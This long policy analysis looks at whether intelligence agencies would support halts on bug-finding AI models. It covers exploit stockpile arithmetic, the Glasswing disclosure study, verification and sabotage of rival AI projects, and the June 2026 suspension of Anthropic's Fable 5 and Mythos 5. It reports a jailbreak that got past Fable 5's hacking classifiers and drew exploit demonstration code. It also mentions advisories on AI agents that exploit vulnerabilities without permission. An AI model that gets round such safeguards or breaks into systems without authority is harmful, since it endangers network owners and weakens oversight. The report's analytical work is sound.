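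But this estimate works only if both searches are random, and Anthropic's were not. The cooperating agents chose where to look and specialised, while the others stayed in their assigned areas. Two groups that look in different places will find few of the same flaws, even if flaws are sparse. The experiment also compared two ways of organising a search, not two models.

On a set of 898 known flaws that Mosk cites, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120. These totals don't show how many flaws both models exploited. Mythos could have exploited all of GPT-5.5's 120 or none of them. Laboratories could easily publish the overlap, which would be better evidence of how long stockpiles last than the scores are.

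There may be some flaws that only the best model can find. Mosk cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, that two leading Chinese models did about as well on hacking tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If the NSA used the newest American model to find a flaw that no older model could find, Chinese models would be able to find it about half a year later. The exploit would probably last longer than that, because a model that can find a flaw won't necessarily do so. But a NOBUS judgement that depends on having a better model would need review every few months rather than every year. A training halt that bound both countries would preserve the gap, so the NSA's exclusive flaws would stay exclusive for longer.

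### How quickly makers fix what AI finds

Rediscovery reduces a stockpile's value mainly when somebody fixes the flaw. Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, reports that Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, three well-known figures in American cybersecurity, all believed AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them. The record for open-source software supports their view, since Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported.

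Large companies have done much better. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) gives the example of Mozilla, which used Mythos to find 271 flaws in the Firefox browser and fixed them all. The post says attackers will never be able to use these flaws again, though that is true only for up-to-date copies of Firefox. If any of the 271 were in a stockpile, they lost most of their value when Mozilla released the patch.

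An agency's losses thus depend heavily on whose software its exploits attack. The makers of browsers and the main operating systems have good models and the staff to fix the flaws those models find. But exploits for a small open-source library, or for a router whose maker has gone out of business, may last nearly as long as they did in 2017.

The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) adds that technology companies' own staff found many of the new flaws with AI. It also reports that the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws had shown no increase by July. Google's count of exploited flaws did rise in 2026. The two sources may differ because they have different rules for including a flaw. Neither shows a fall, although a fall would be expected if attackers were running short of exploits.

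### The Glasswing study

Mosk provides the best measurement of how AI affects losses, using the companies that received Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The treated group is the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May 2026. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using the model. Mosk collected 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026 and compared how the two groups' numbers changed after April 2026. The method assumes that the numbers would have changed in parallel without Glasswing, as they had in the months before the partners got access. A test using a false launch date one year earlier found no effect.

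Relative to the Chinese firms, companies with Mythos more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per company each month. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws as before, and twice as many flaws that an attacker could exploit over the internet without a password. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, which counts against the prediction that discovery would overwhelm them.

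Independent researchers had no access to Mythos, so they were now competing with it to find flaws in the Glasswing companies' code. A researcher who had previously worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. Few researchers stopped looking for flaws altogether. An agency's exploits for products outside the programme therefore became less safe too. For example, if Harrow was not a Glasswing partner, more people were now reading Courier's code.

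The results on attacks are harder to interpret, because the share of flaws that attackers exploited fell while the number did not change. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the treated companies' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. The chance that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when it became public fell by about 70%. Both fell because the companies published many more flaws that nobody was known to be attacking.

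Mosk thinks defenders were finding flaws that attackers had not yet found. If so, Mythos did little damage to existing stockpiles in its first six months and mainly left fewer flaws for attackers to find later. But the data would look the same if agencies already held some of these flaws. If the NSA had used a flaw without getting caught, and Microsoft then found and patched it, Mosk's records would list it as never exploited. The study therefore cannot determine which patches took an exploit away from an agency.

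The study allows a rough estimate of the loss rate. If an agency's flaws are as easy to find as the average flaw, doubling disclosures doubles the chance that the maker will find any one of them. The loss rate for these companies' products would then have risen from 0.145 to about 0.29. Without the Chinese comparison, the treated companies' monthly disclosures had reached more than four times their 2025 average by June, which gives a loss rate of about 0.58. Both rates are well below the 1.45 at which a universal halt starts to help the agency in the example. With 200 new exploits a year, the agency would have a stockpile of 690 at the lower rate and 345 at the higher one, compared with 138 under a universal halt.

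On these numbers, an agency with a good model should oppose a halt even if it also binds the agency's rivals. But the tenfold increase in finds is invented, and if AI only doubled the agency's finds, the two cases would be about equal. Disclosures also lag behind discoveries, and the partners had not yet disclosed most of the serious flaws they found in the first month.

### Whether exploitable flaws could run out

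The calculations so far assume that an agency can keep finding 200 exploits a year indefinitely. Matthew Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Everything is about to “go dark”* that it may not be able to. He has the unusual worry that AI will make software "much too secure".

His argument starts with encryption. Around 2010 Apple began encrypting iPhone data with a key that depends on the owner's passcode, and in 2011 it added end-to-end encryption to its text messages, so that only the sender and recipient could read them. By 2016 nearly a billion WhatsApp users had the same protection by default. In 2014 James Comey, then director of the FBI, warned that investigators were "going dark", or losing access to conversations and data. He wanted technology companies to provide a way in. Companies resisted, and the pressure eased because governments could hack phones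 instead, as the FBI did in 2016 when it paid for a way to unlock the locked iPhone.

Agencies can hack phones only as long as the phones have flaws. Green expects major software to run out of remotely exploitable flaws over roughly the next two years, as makers use AI to find and fix them. Ofonagoro (2026) notes in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that the agencies would then compete with makers' AI systems for the same flaws. Green welcomes the better security, but he fears that governments will respond by forcing companies to build in deliberate weaknesses (backdoors). Foreign spies would look for those too, just when American companies were finally learning to defend their systems. He admits he doesn't know what to do about it.

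ThreatCluster's *AI Threatens Government Hacking Capabilities Amid Vulnerability Decline*, a summary of TechCrunch's 31 August 2026 coverage of the debate, mentions the researcher Luna Tong, who sees a "gold rush" in bug discovery now and expects scarcity later. An obvious objection to Green is that programmers keep adding flaws, and with AI they write code faster than ever. This is a good reason to doubt that software in general will run out of flaws. The objection is weaker for the core of a phone's operating system, which changes more slowly than apps and has some of the world's best security teams protecting it. Police and spies who break into phones rely mostly on flaws in that core.

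Luta Security's objection to Gold Eagle, that finding bugs was never the bottleneck, applies here too. If nobody installs a patch, the agency can still use the flaw. The Coruna kit worked on iPhones that were years out of date, and many routers never receive an update. Flaws could therefore become scarce in new iPhones long before they become scarce in the equipment that Chinese espionage groups often attack.

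A small change to the stockpile formula shows how a gold rush could turn into scarcity. Suppose programmers add a fixed number of flaws to a product each year, and outsiders find and fix a certain share of the unknown ones. If outsiders start to search twice as fast, the number of unknown flaws eventually falls by half. An agency that searches as hard as before then finds half as many, and each lasts half as long, so its stockpile falls to a quarter of its old size. The agency would have to search four times as fast just to stay level. (This holds as long as the agency knows only a small part of the unknown flaws.)

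Now suppose that AI makes both the agency and outsiders search ten times as fast. At first the old flaws are all still there, so the agency finds 200 a year instead of 20. Its loss rate rises to 1.45, and its stockpile stays near 138. As outsiders fix the old flaws, the agency's finds drop back towards 20 a year, but the loss rate stays high, and the stockpile eventually shrinks to about 14. About 95% of the decline in the number of unknown flaws happens within two years.

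That matches Green's timetable, but only because the example assumes that outsiders speed up tenfold. With the doubling that Mosk measured, the number of unknown flaws would move less than halfway to its new level in two years, and with the fourfold rise in raw disclosures, it would move about 70% of the way. Green is probably right about the direction for phones and browsers, but the date is probably too early unless makers' search speeds up much more.

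The agency's interest in a halt would change over time. In the tenfold example, a universal halt in the first months would gain the agency nothing, because it holds about 138 exploits with or without one. Two years later it holds about 40, and a year after that about 22. A halt then would slow outsiders again, but the old flaws would already be gone, and the agency would have to wait for programmers to introduce new ones.

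## Why security services would resist a halt, and when they might support one

A halt could leave an agency with more exploits or fewer, depending mostly on whether the halt applies to the agency and how fast software makers fix the flaws AI finds. Agencies also worry about rivals and have their own networks to defend, and the need to defend those networks could make a halt attractive. Officials rarely discuss this on the record, so much of the evidence from 2026 comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

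### A new source of exploits

The simplest reason to expect agencies to resist a halt is that they need a steady supply of exploits, AI models can provide them faster than staff or brokers can, and a halt would take those models away or stop them from improving.

American intelligence agencies took an early interest in AI that can find security flaws. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* quoted an unnamed person familiar with several agencies' thinking, who said the agencies wanted both secure code and AI "to find network vulnerabilities". The person did not say whose networks. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command who now works for the consultancy PwC, saw "huge potential" in such models for the government's offensive hackers.

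In June the Financial Times, citing unnamed "people familiar with the arrangement", reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help adapt it. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, these sources expected the model to help the NSA get into networks in countries such as China and Iran, but did not know whether the engineers were assisting live operations. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, describes the same report more cautiously, writing that the NSA first ran Mythos on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and had begun to explore offensive uses. An agency still exploring a tool would lose less from a suspension than one whose operations depend on it.

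If the newspaper's sources are right, the NSA wanted the model badly enough to work around a political ban. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, then declared the company a "supply chain risk", and the White House ordered every federal agency to phase out its products. The NSA may not have defied anyone, since a phase-out allows some continued use and two courts had issued contradictory rulings on the dispute. Still, a general order did not keep the model out of the agency, so a halt would need to restrict access more effectively.

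The argument is weaker against a training halt, because the agency would keep the model it has. It also depends on an agency always being able to use more exploits. But each break-in needs people to plan it, keep it hidden and read what comes back, so the two-hundredth exploit of the year is much less useful than the tenth. An agency with a good current model might therefore be fairly willing to give up the next one if it believed its rivals would do the same.

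### A rival that continues in secret

American officials would fear that China might sign an agreement and carry on anyway. This fear justifies refusing a halt only if China could hide a forbidden model, the United States would fail to notice in time, and the harm from cheating would outweigh the benefit of an agreement that both sides keep.

Whether China could hide a model depends on the kind of halt. Training a leading model takes a large, power-hungry data centre, which a foreign government has some chance of spotting. Running a finished model takes far less equipment, so a security service could copy the model onto its own servers and use it in an ordinary office building. No government can recall a model that its developer has published for anyone to download. Secret cheating is therefore a much better objection to an access suspension than to a training halt.

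The harm from cheating would fall mainly on American networks. If the MSS secretly kept a model and found the missing check in Courier, it would not tell Harrow, so the NSA's exploit would keep working. But Chinese hackers could use the same flaw against American hospitals. Harrow would be less likely to find and fix the flaw first if the halt had also taken away its bug-finding models. A suspension that let software makers keep their models would reduce this danger.

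A simple calculation shows how much trust an agreement needs. Let *B* be what a country gains if both sides comply, *C* what it loses if the rival cheats undetected, and *p* the chance that the rival cheats. Signing is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pC* on average, so it makes sense only if

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *C*).

In an invented example, undetected cheating does nine times as much harm to a country as compliance does good. The country should then refuse to sign a halt if it thinks the chance of cheating is above 10%. If its spies would catch nine cheats out of ten early enough for it to resume its own work without loss, it can sign as long as the chance of cheating is below about 53%. The example illustrates why a country's willingness to sign depends heavily on its ability to detect cheating.

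Direct evidence of what China would do is scarce. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, told Defense One that China would "weaponize" models once they reached the level of Mythos. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) mentions concern that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may soon catch up with American models. Better evidence than these outsiders' forecasts comes from the software flaws that companies and researchers give the MSS. It suggests that the agency would use a good model if it had one, but it doesn't show whether Beijing would break an agreement.

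Chinese officials likewise have little reason to trust an American promise that they cannot check. The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model after the White House had told agencies to stop using the company's products, which suggests that the American government either could not keep a model out of its own spy agency or did not want to.

### What tests and inspections would reveal

Checking whether a model has met the trigger for a halt gives agencies more reasons to resist one. Suppose the NSA reports that a new model has met the trigger because it found the missing check in Courier. Anyone who reads the report can warn Harrow. The agency could instead say that the model found 30 of the 100 flaws in its stockpile, without naming them. But a foreign service that read this would know the size of the stockpile, and that anyone running the same model could expect to find nearly a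 third of it.

The risk of exposing an agency's stockpile is a sound reason to withhold certain test results, but not to oppose every halt. Graders can test a model on flaws that are already public, or an agency can run a secret test and announce only whether the model passed. The June 2026 executive order already gives the NSA's director a classified test to run. This lets the agency keep its stockpile secret, but other countries would have to take the NSA's word for the result.

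Inspections are harder to arrange. If a halt covers intelligence agencies, someone must confirm that they aren't running a forbidden model on classified computers. Those computers may also hold the names of targets, stolen documents and working exploits. An inspector who sees enough to rule out a hidden model could learn a lot about these, and foreign inspectors would presumably report to their own governments.

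Arms control offers a partial way to protect secrets during inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off its computers before inspectors enter. This procedure, called managed access, protects secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It would help much less in a search for a forbidden AI model, because inspectors would need to examine the computers. They could instead count the chips in a building and measure its electricity use, but this might expose only a large training run and would probably miss a copied model on a few racks of servers.

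Governments can avoid some inspections by controlling where the model runs. If it stays on the developer's computers and the agency uses it remotely, the developer can cut the agency off without entering a classified site. Parts of the NSA lost access to a later model, Mythos 5, in June 2026 after the White House restricted its export. Agencies would probably want their own copy, since they have good reason to dislike depending on a developer that could also see what they ask the model to do.

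### Advice from an agency that uses the tool

An agency that both judges a model's danger and uses the model has a motive to understate the danger. It could prevent a halt without openly resisting one, by never recommending a halt in its assessments.

So far, the public record doesn't show agencies playing down the danger. On 22 June 2026 the cyber defence chiefs of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they predicted that AI would transform both attack and defence within months, not years. They expected new zero-days and said AI was already making attacks easier for unskilled people and shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its use.

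If the agencies' interests affected the warning, they affected the remedies it proposed. The chiefs told company leaders to patch faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access to important ones and use AI in their own defence. They did not suggest slowing or stopping AI development. That fits the theory that agencies want to keep AI as a tool, but it is weak evidence because the chiefs were addressing company boards, which cannot negotiate a halt. The signatories also lead defensive organisations or departments. David Imbordino signed as the NSA's director of cybersecurity, and the people who run the agency's foreign hacking may want something different.

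In October, the NSA again openly acknowledged the danger of AI hacking and treated it as something to manage. It joined CISA and other bodies in publishing ten practices for handling AI agents that act outside their users' intent. One danger they describe is an agent that finds and exploits a vulnerability to enter a system without permission. They advise organisations to plan for such incidents during testing, detect them early and contain them.

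British evidence comes almost entirely from the defensive side, and there is little to show whether GCHQ uses frontier models to break into foreign networks. Richard Horne signed the June warning as head of GCHQ's defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, so Britain, too, gets its warnings from an organisation that spies. But ministers can also consult the AI Security Institute, which sits outside the intelligence agencies and has no stockpile. Its advice would make it harder for GCHQ to sway the decision in its own interest unnoticed, provided the institute could see enough of the secret evidence to disagree.

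### Protecting their own networks

Agencies must defend systems as well as attack them, which gives them their best public reason to support a halt. Government networks run much of the same software as everyone else's. If attackers use AI to find flaws faster than administrators can install patches, those networks will become steadily less safe, and a halt that bound the attackers would slow the decline.

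In April, Adamski told Defense One to expect "a real equity conversation", because if American hackers exploit a flaw in an adversary's network, the country must also be able to defend its own critical infrastructure against that flaw. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process exists to settle this conflict between exploiting a flaw and defending against it. Adamski was predicting that agencies would have to argue more often over which flaws to keep, not that they would support a halt.

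In June Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that, according to the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, Mythos had broken into nearly all the country's classified systems within hours. The remark spread widely after The Economist cited it. The magazine's defence editor then relayed an unnamed American official's statement that Warner had misunderstood. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that the official described an authorised exercise in which the government's own testers attacked internal networks to find weaknesses. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) also cites an official who said the model found flaws in such a test.

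Warner's remark is second-hand and the official is anonymous, so it is unclear how far the model got. But in both accounts the model found ways to attack classified systems, which would worry any agency responsible for them.

The same test also gives the agency a reason to want the model. The testers used Mythos to find weaknesses before an enemy did, and they would find fewer without it. An agency that cares mainly about defence should therefore oppose a suspension that covers its own testers and the companies whose software it runs. It has more reason to support a training halt, because defenders would keep their current tools while attackers' tools stopped improving.

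Maintainers would need a long training halt to clear the existing backlog. Between 22 May and 2 November 2026, Anthropic's count of patches for the open-source flaws it had reported rose by 532. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the remaining 4,458, even if nobody reported another. Maintainers may have fixed some without telling Anthropic, and they could fix the most dangerous ones first. A six-month halt would still help, but agencies could reasonably doubt that it would make up for losing the next generation of defensive tools.

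### Criminals and smaller states

The NSA and the MSS could break into well-defended systems before AI models could, while most criminals and many governments either couldn't or had to buy the means. A widely available model helps these weaker attackers most, so the strongest agencies could gain from keeping such models scarce, even if they sometimes had to do without them.

Rivals can share this reason. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants criminals to shut down its hospitals, or a small hostile state to read its diplomats' mail. Hayden Smith, a co-founder of the security company Hunted Labs, told Defense One in April that the chance of Mythos reaching the wrong hands was "barely a hypothetical", even with careful vetting. If the two governments agree with Smith, they have a common interest in restricting such models, much as nuclear powers have cooperated to keep other countries from getting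 the bomb.

But a halt serves this purpose only while the restricted models are well ahead of those anyone can download. Leading Chinese models trail American ones by about half a year, and some Chinese developers publish theirs, so an American suspension alone would not keep a given ability from criminals for much longer than that. An agreement that stopped both countries from training and publishing more capable models could keep it from them for much longer.

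Smaller states have little reason to welcome such an agreement. They would see two countries with large hacking agencies, and probably exemptions for both, telling everyone else to do without. Some could host a laboratory outside the agreement, which would find buyers for its exploits.

### Preserving existing stockpiles

An agency might also support a halt to keep software makers from using AI to find the flaws it has stockpiled. In the stockpile model, the agency gains most if it is exempt from the halt.

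An agency with this motive would have good reason to hide it, and could say instead that it wanted to keep a dangerous tool from criminals.

Outsiders can distinguish the two motives by looking at who an agency wants to keep access to the models. An agency that mainly fears criminals should want Microsoft, Apple and Harrow to keep theirs, because each patch blocks an attack. An agency that wants to preserve its stockpile should want those companies to lose access too, or at least to be limited in how much code they can scan. A proposal that exempted intelligence agencies but not software makers would deserve strong suspicion.

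Agencies' behaviour in 2026 gives little support to the stockpile motive. The Five Eyes chiefs urged companies to patch faster and use AI to find vulnerabilities, and the NSA helps to run Gold Eagle, which is supposed to get flaws fixed. Both efforts shorten the life of the agencies' own exploits. An agency's offensive side may still argue against such efforts in private, or quietly protect a few valuable flaws while the defensive side encourages everyone to fix the rest.

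### The warning about current cryptography

In December 2026 the American government had to respond to AI discoveries that could have been very useful to its spies. On the 2nd, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics meant to resist quantum computers. British and Australian agencies also urged a faster switch, Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

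The agencies did not say who had found what. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and are unrelated to the papers Anthropic had published days earlier on lattice cryptography, another branch of the field. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

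They also did not name the affected systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the early guesses. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem affects 256-bit elliptic curves, a method that protects much of the web's traffic. Schneier wrote that an unnamed "reliable source" had told him one such curve was broken, but added that cryptographers use "broken" for weaknesses far short of a practical attack. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the guidance itself contains no claim that anyone has broken or weakened these methods.

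The NSA, a spy agency that reads encrypted messages, therefore helped warn the world to change its encryption. This is evidence that the defensive side can win, especially since the government doesn't approve the methods in question for its most sensitive systems, which left the civilian economy more exposed than the NSA. The advice also has a drawback, because the recommended algorithms are all relatively new. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised that the agency pushed so hard for them.

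But the NSA had less to gain from secrecy than with an ordinary zero-day. Two companies had already found weaknesses independently, so a third laboratory, perhaps a Chinese one, could soon do the same. Nobody outside the agency knows whether it had already found these weaknesses itself.

A codebreaker also loses less from a public warning than a hacker loses from a patch. The NSA loses its way in when a ministry patches Courier, but if the ministry changes its encryption, any messages the NSA has already recorded are still in the old form. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to read later, and it could do the same to them. Changing encryption will be slow, too. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, but an executive order from June gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for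 the rest. If the weaknesses turn out to be usable in practice, anyone who knows the methods could use them for years against organisations that move late.

The governments called for the weaknesses to be repaired but did not ask the companies to stop developing the models that found them. The companies imposed limits of their own. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards so that their models will not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. In the post that Tsai quotes, Schneier cites a report that OpenAI told its researchers to stop such work. He expects this to help for only a few months, until freely available models catch up. The companies argue that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Agencies can use the same argument against a halt on bug-finding models, but it fails if the halt binds adversaries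 too.

### Exploits that help to enforce a halt

Exploits can also help a halt to work. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training more capable models, and the NSA has an exploit for a program that Chinese data centres use to assign jobs to their computers. The agency could use it to see whether thousands of chips were working together on one large job, which would suggest a forbidden training run. A country would use this kind of spying to reach the nine-in-ten detection rate that made an agreement much easier to accept.

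The best-known proposal to go beyond spying is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before it produced a system that could give the rival lasting dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

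Their response escalates in steps. A state starts by spying on the rival's project, then secretly interferes with it, for example by corrupting the training data or the model. If that fails, it can openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the site. Zero-days matter most in the early steps. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that a single zero-day in the iPhone or the office messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies' projects.

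An agency could use this to defend its stockpile to people who favour a halt. It could argue that without its exploits it can't see whether China is cheating and has less to threaten China with, and that it needs its bug-finding model to replace exploits as they fail. The argument is reasonable up to a point, but watching a few dozen data centres and laboratories takes far fewer exploits than spying on the whole world. It justifies keeping a small, specialised collection and some way to renew it, but not exempting everything an intelligence agency does.

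Information from an exploit is also hard to share. If the NSA discovers a secret Chinese training run, the president can decide to leave the agreement, but the United States would have to show how it knows in order to convince other governments, and China would then fix the flaw. The access may also be lost through routine security work, because a developer that patches its data centre to keep thieves from stealing its model shuts out foreign monitors too, and no treaty could sensibly forbid patching.

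Sabotage has a related problem. A country can show off its missiles without weakening them, but an exploit soon stops working once it has been demonstrated. China and the United States would therefore each have to guess whether the other could disable a training run, and either could guess wrong. Fear of sabotage might also lead both countries to move their projects to hidden or heavily guarded sites, where spying is harder. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also have in mind a rival on the verge of dominance. A government would be much less willing to risk war over a foreign model that had only passed a threshold for finding software flaws.

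Agencies could be less interested in a treaty if they expect the threat of sabotage to restrain the rival without inspectors or concessions. They would have more reason to support a treaty that relied on them to detect cheating, because they would get a budget for the work and would still need some of their exploits. China's MSS could claim the same role, so each government would have to accept that the other was breaking into its laboratories to check compliance.

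## What happened when the United States suspended two AI models in June 2026

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. Parts of the NSA lost a tool they had been using, which gives some evidence of how intelligence agencies fare when a government takes a capable model away. Both models were available again nineteen days later.

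### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. It set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them would usually still not get anything dangerous.

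Jailbreaking means using unusual prompts to get past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers, including some from the American and British governments, spent thousands of hours on jailbreak attempts before the release. None found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

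At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. The rule covered people abroad, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older models on.

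Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. Anthropic complied, though other experts doubted that the power applied, because Anthropic's customers use its models remotely and the export rules don't control remote access.

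### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, although it has fewer safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick waived the licence for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American companies and institutions. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that on the same day OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, at the government's request.

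The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained a restricted model, as it had been before the order, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for some domestic and foreign partners.

Anthropic had to make concessions in return. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* records complaints from users who found the returned model more restricted. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models, provide staff and computing power for testing them, and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result an "uneasy truce".

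### Why the government acted

The best-documented cause is a report by researchers at Amazon, who found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials on 11 June, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

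The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national-security threat. Both versions could be true if the requests and the deadline came on the Friday. Amodei argued in those calls that the bypass was narrow, so the main dispute was over how serious it was.

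Anthropic defends its position by comparing Fable 5 with other models. In its 12 June statement, it described the flaws as minor and already known, and did not mention the exploit code. By 30 June it had tested at least eight other models on that code, including its small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who also read Amazon's report, told the Washington Examiner (*Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access*, 2026) that the researchers had obtained test scripts that someone could turn into a demonstration of an attack. Her account is closer to Anthropic's description than to the administration's alarm.

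Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing dangerous out of the model, but weaker evidence that the same prompts would have failed on harder tasks. Officials also had to decide before Anthropic had finished its tests. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's AI testing centre later examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's technical staff had a better opinion of the model than its secretary did when he wrote the letter.

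A jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately given that model's users fewer safeguards, so the concern was more likely about who the users were. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. How the White House came to suspect this, and which group it meant, is unclear. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that officials thought Anthropic had given the model to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

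Anthropic replied that the White House never mentioned Chinese access when the two discussed the jailbreak and the controls. Lutnick's letter did mention a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries would use the models, but he could have seen that risk without any evidence of a breach.

The third possible cause is the NSA's test of Mythos on classified systems. Senator Warner made his remark about it on 11 June, the day of Jassy's warning and the day before the order. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* cites an unnamed official who cautioned that the model had not necessarily been able to exploit the flaws as fast as it found them. The testers probably used the older Mythos Preview, because the test took place through Project Glasswing and Mythos 5 was only two days old when Warner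 spoke.

None of the officials quoted gave the test as a reason for the order. But one told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the new models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national-security systems, which might take a few weeks. An official might well say that after a test had found holes in those systems. The most likely explanation is that Amazon's report prompted the order, and the test and the suspicions about China made officials less willing to wait.

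Some people suspected the order was politically motivated. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon since February over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare" against the company or extreme hawkishness. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later support him to some extent, since OpenAI had no such dispute.

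### What the agencies lost and kept

The order was aimed at foreigners. The NSA, whose staff are American citizens, lost Mythos 5 as a side effect of how Anthropic complied. Defense One spoke to two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said some NSA analysts had received notice that they would lose Mythos. An American official said the agency's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, had lost it too, because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing.

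Defense One's second source said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. About 200 organisations, including the US government, had Mythos Preview, and some kept it through the shutdown, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed that they had kept access. On 17 June, five days into the suspension, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA had full access to the preview but still no clear guidance about it from the White House.

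The red teams' loss of access is harder to explain, because other Glasswing members kept the preview. Perhaps the official meant only Mythos 5, or someone in the government told the NSA to stop using both. Allies fared worse. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join Glasswing but learned after the order that it would get no access.

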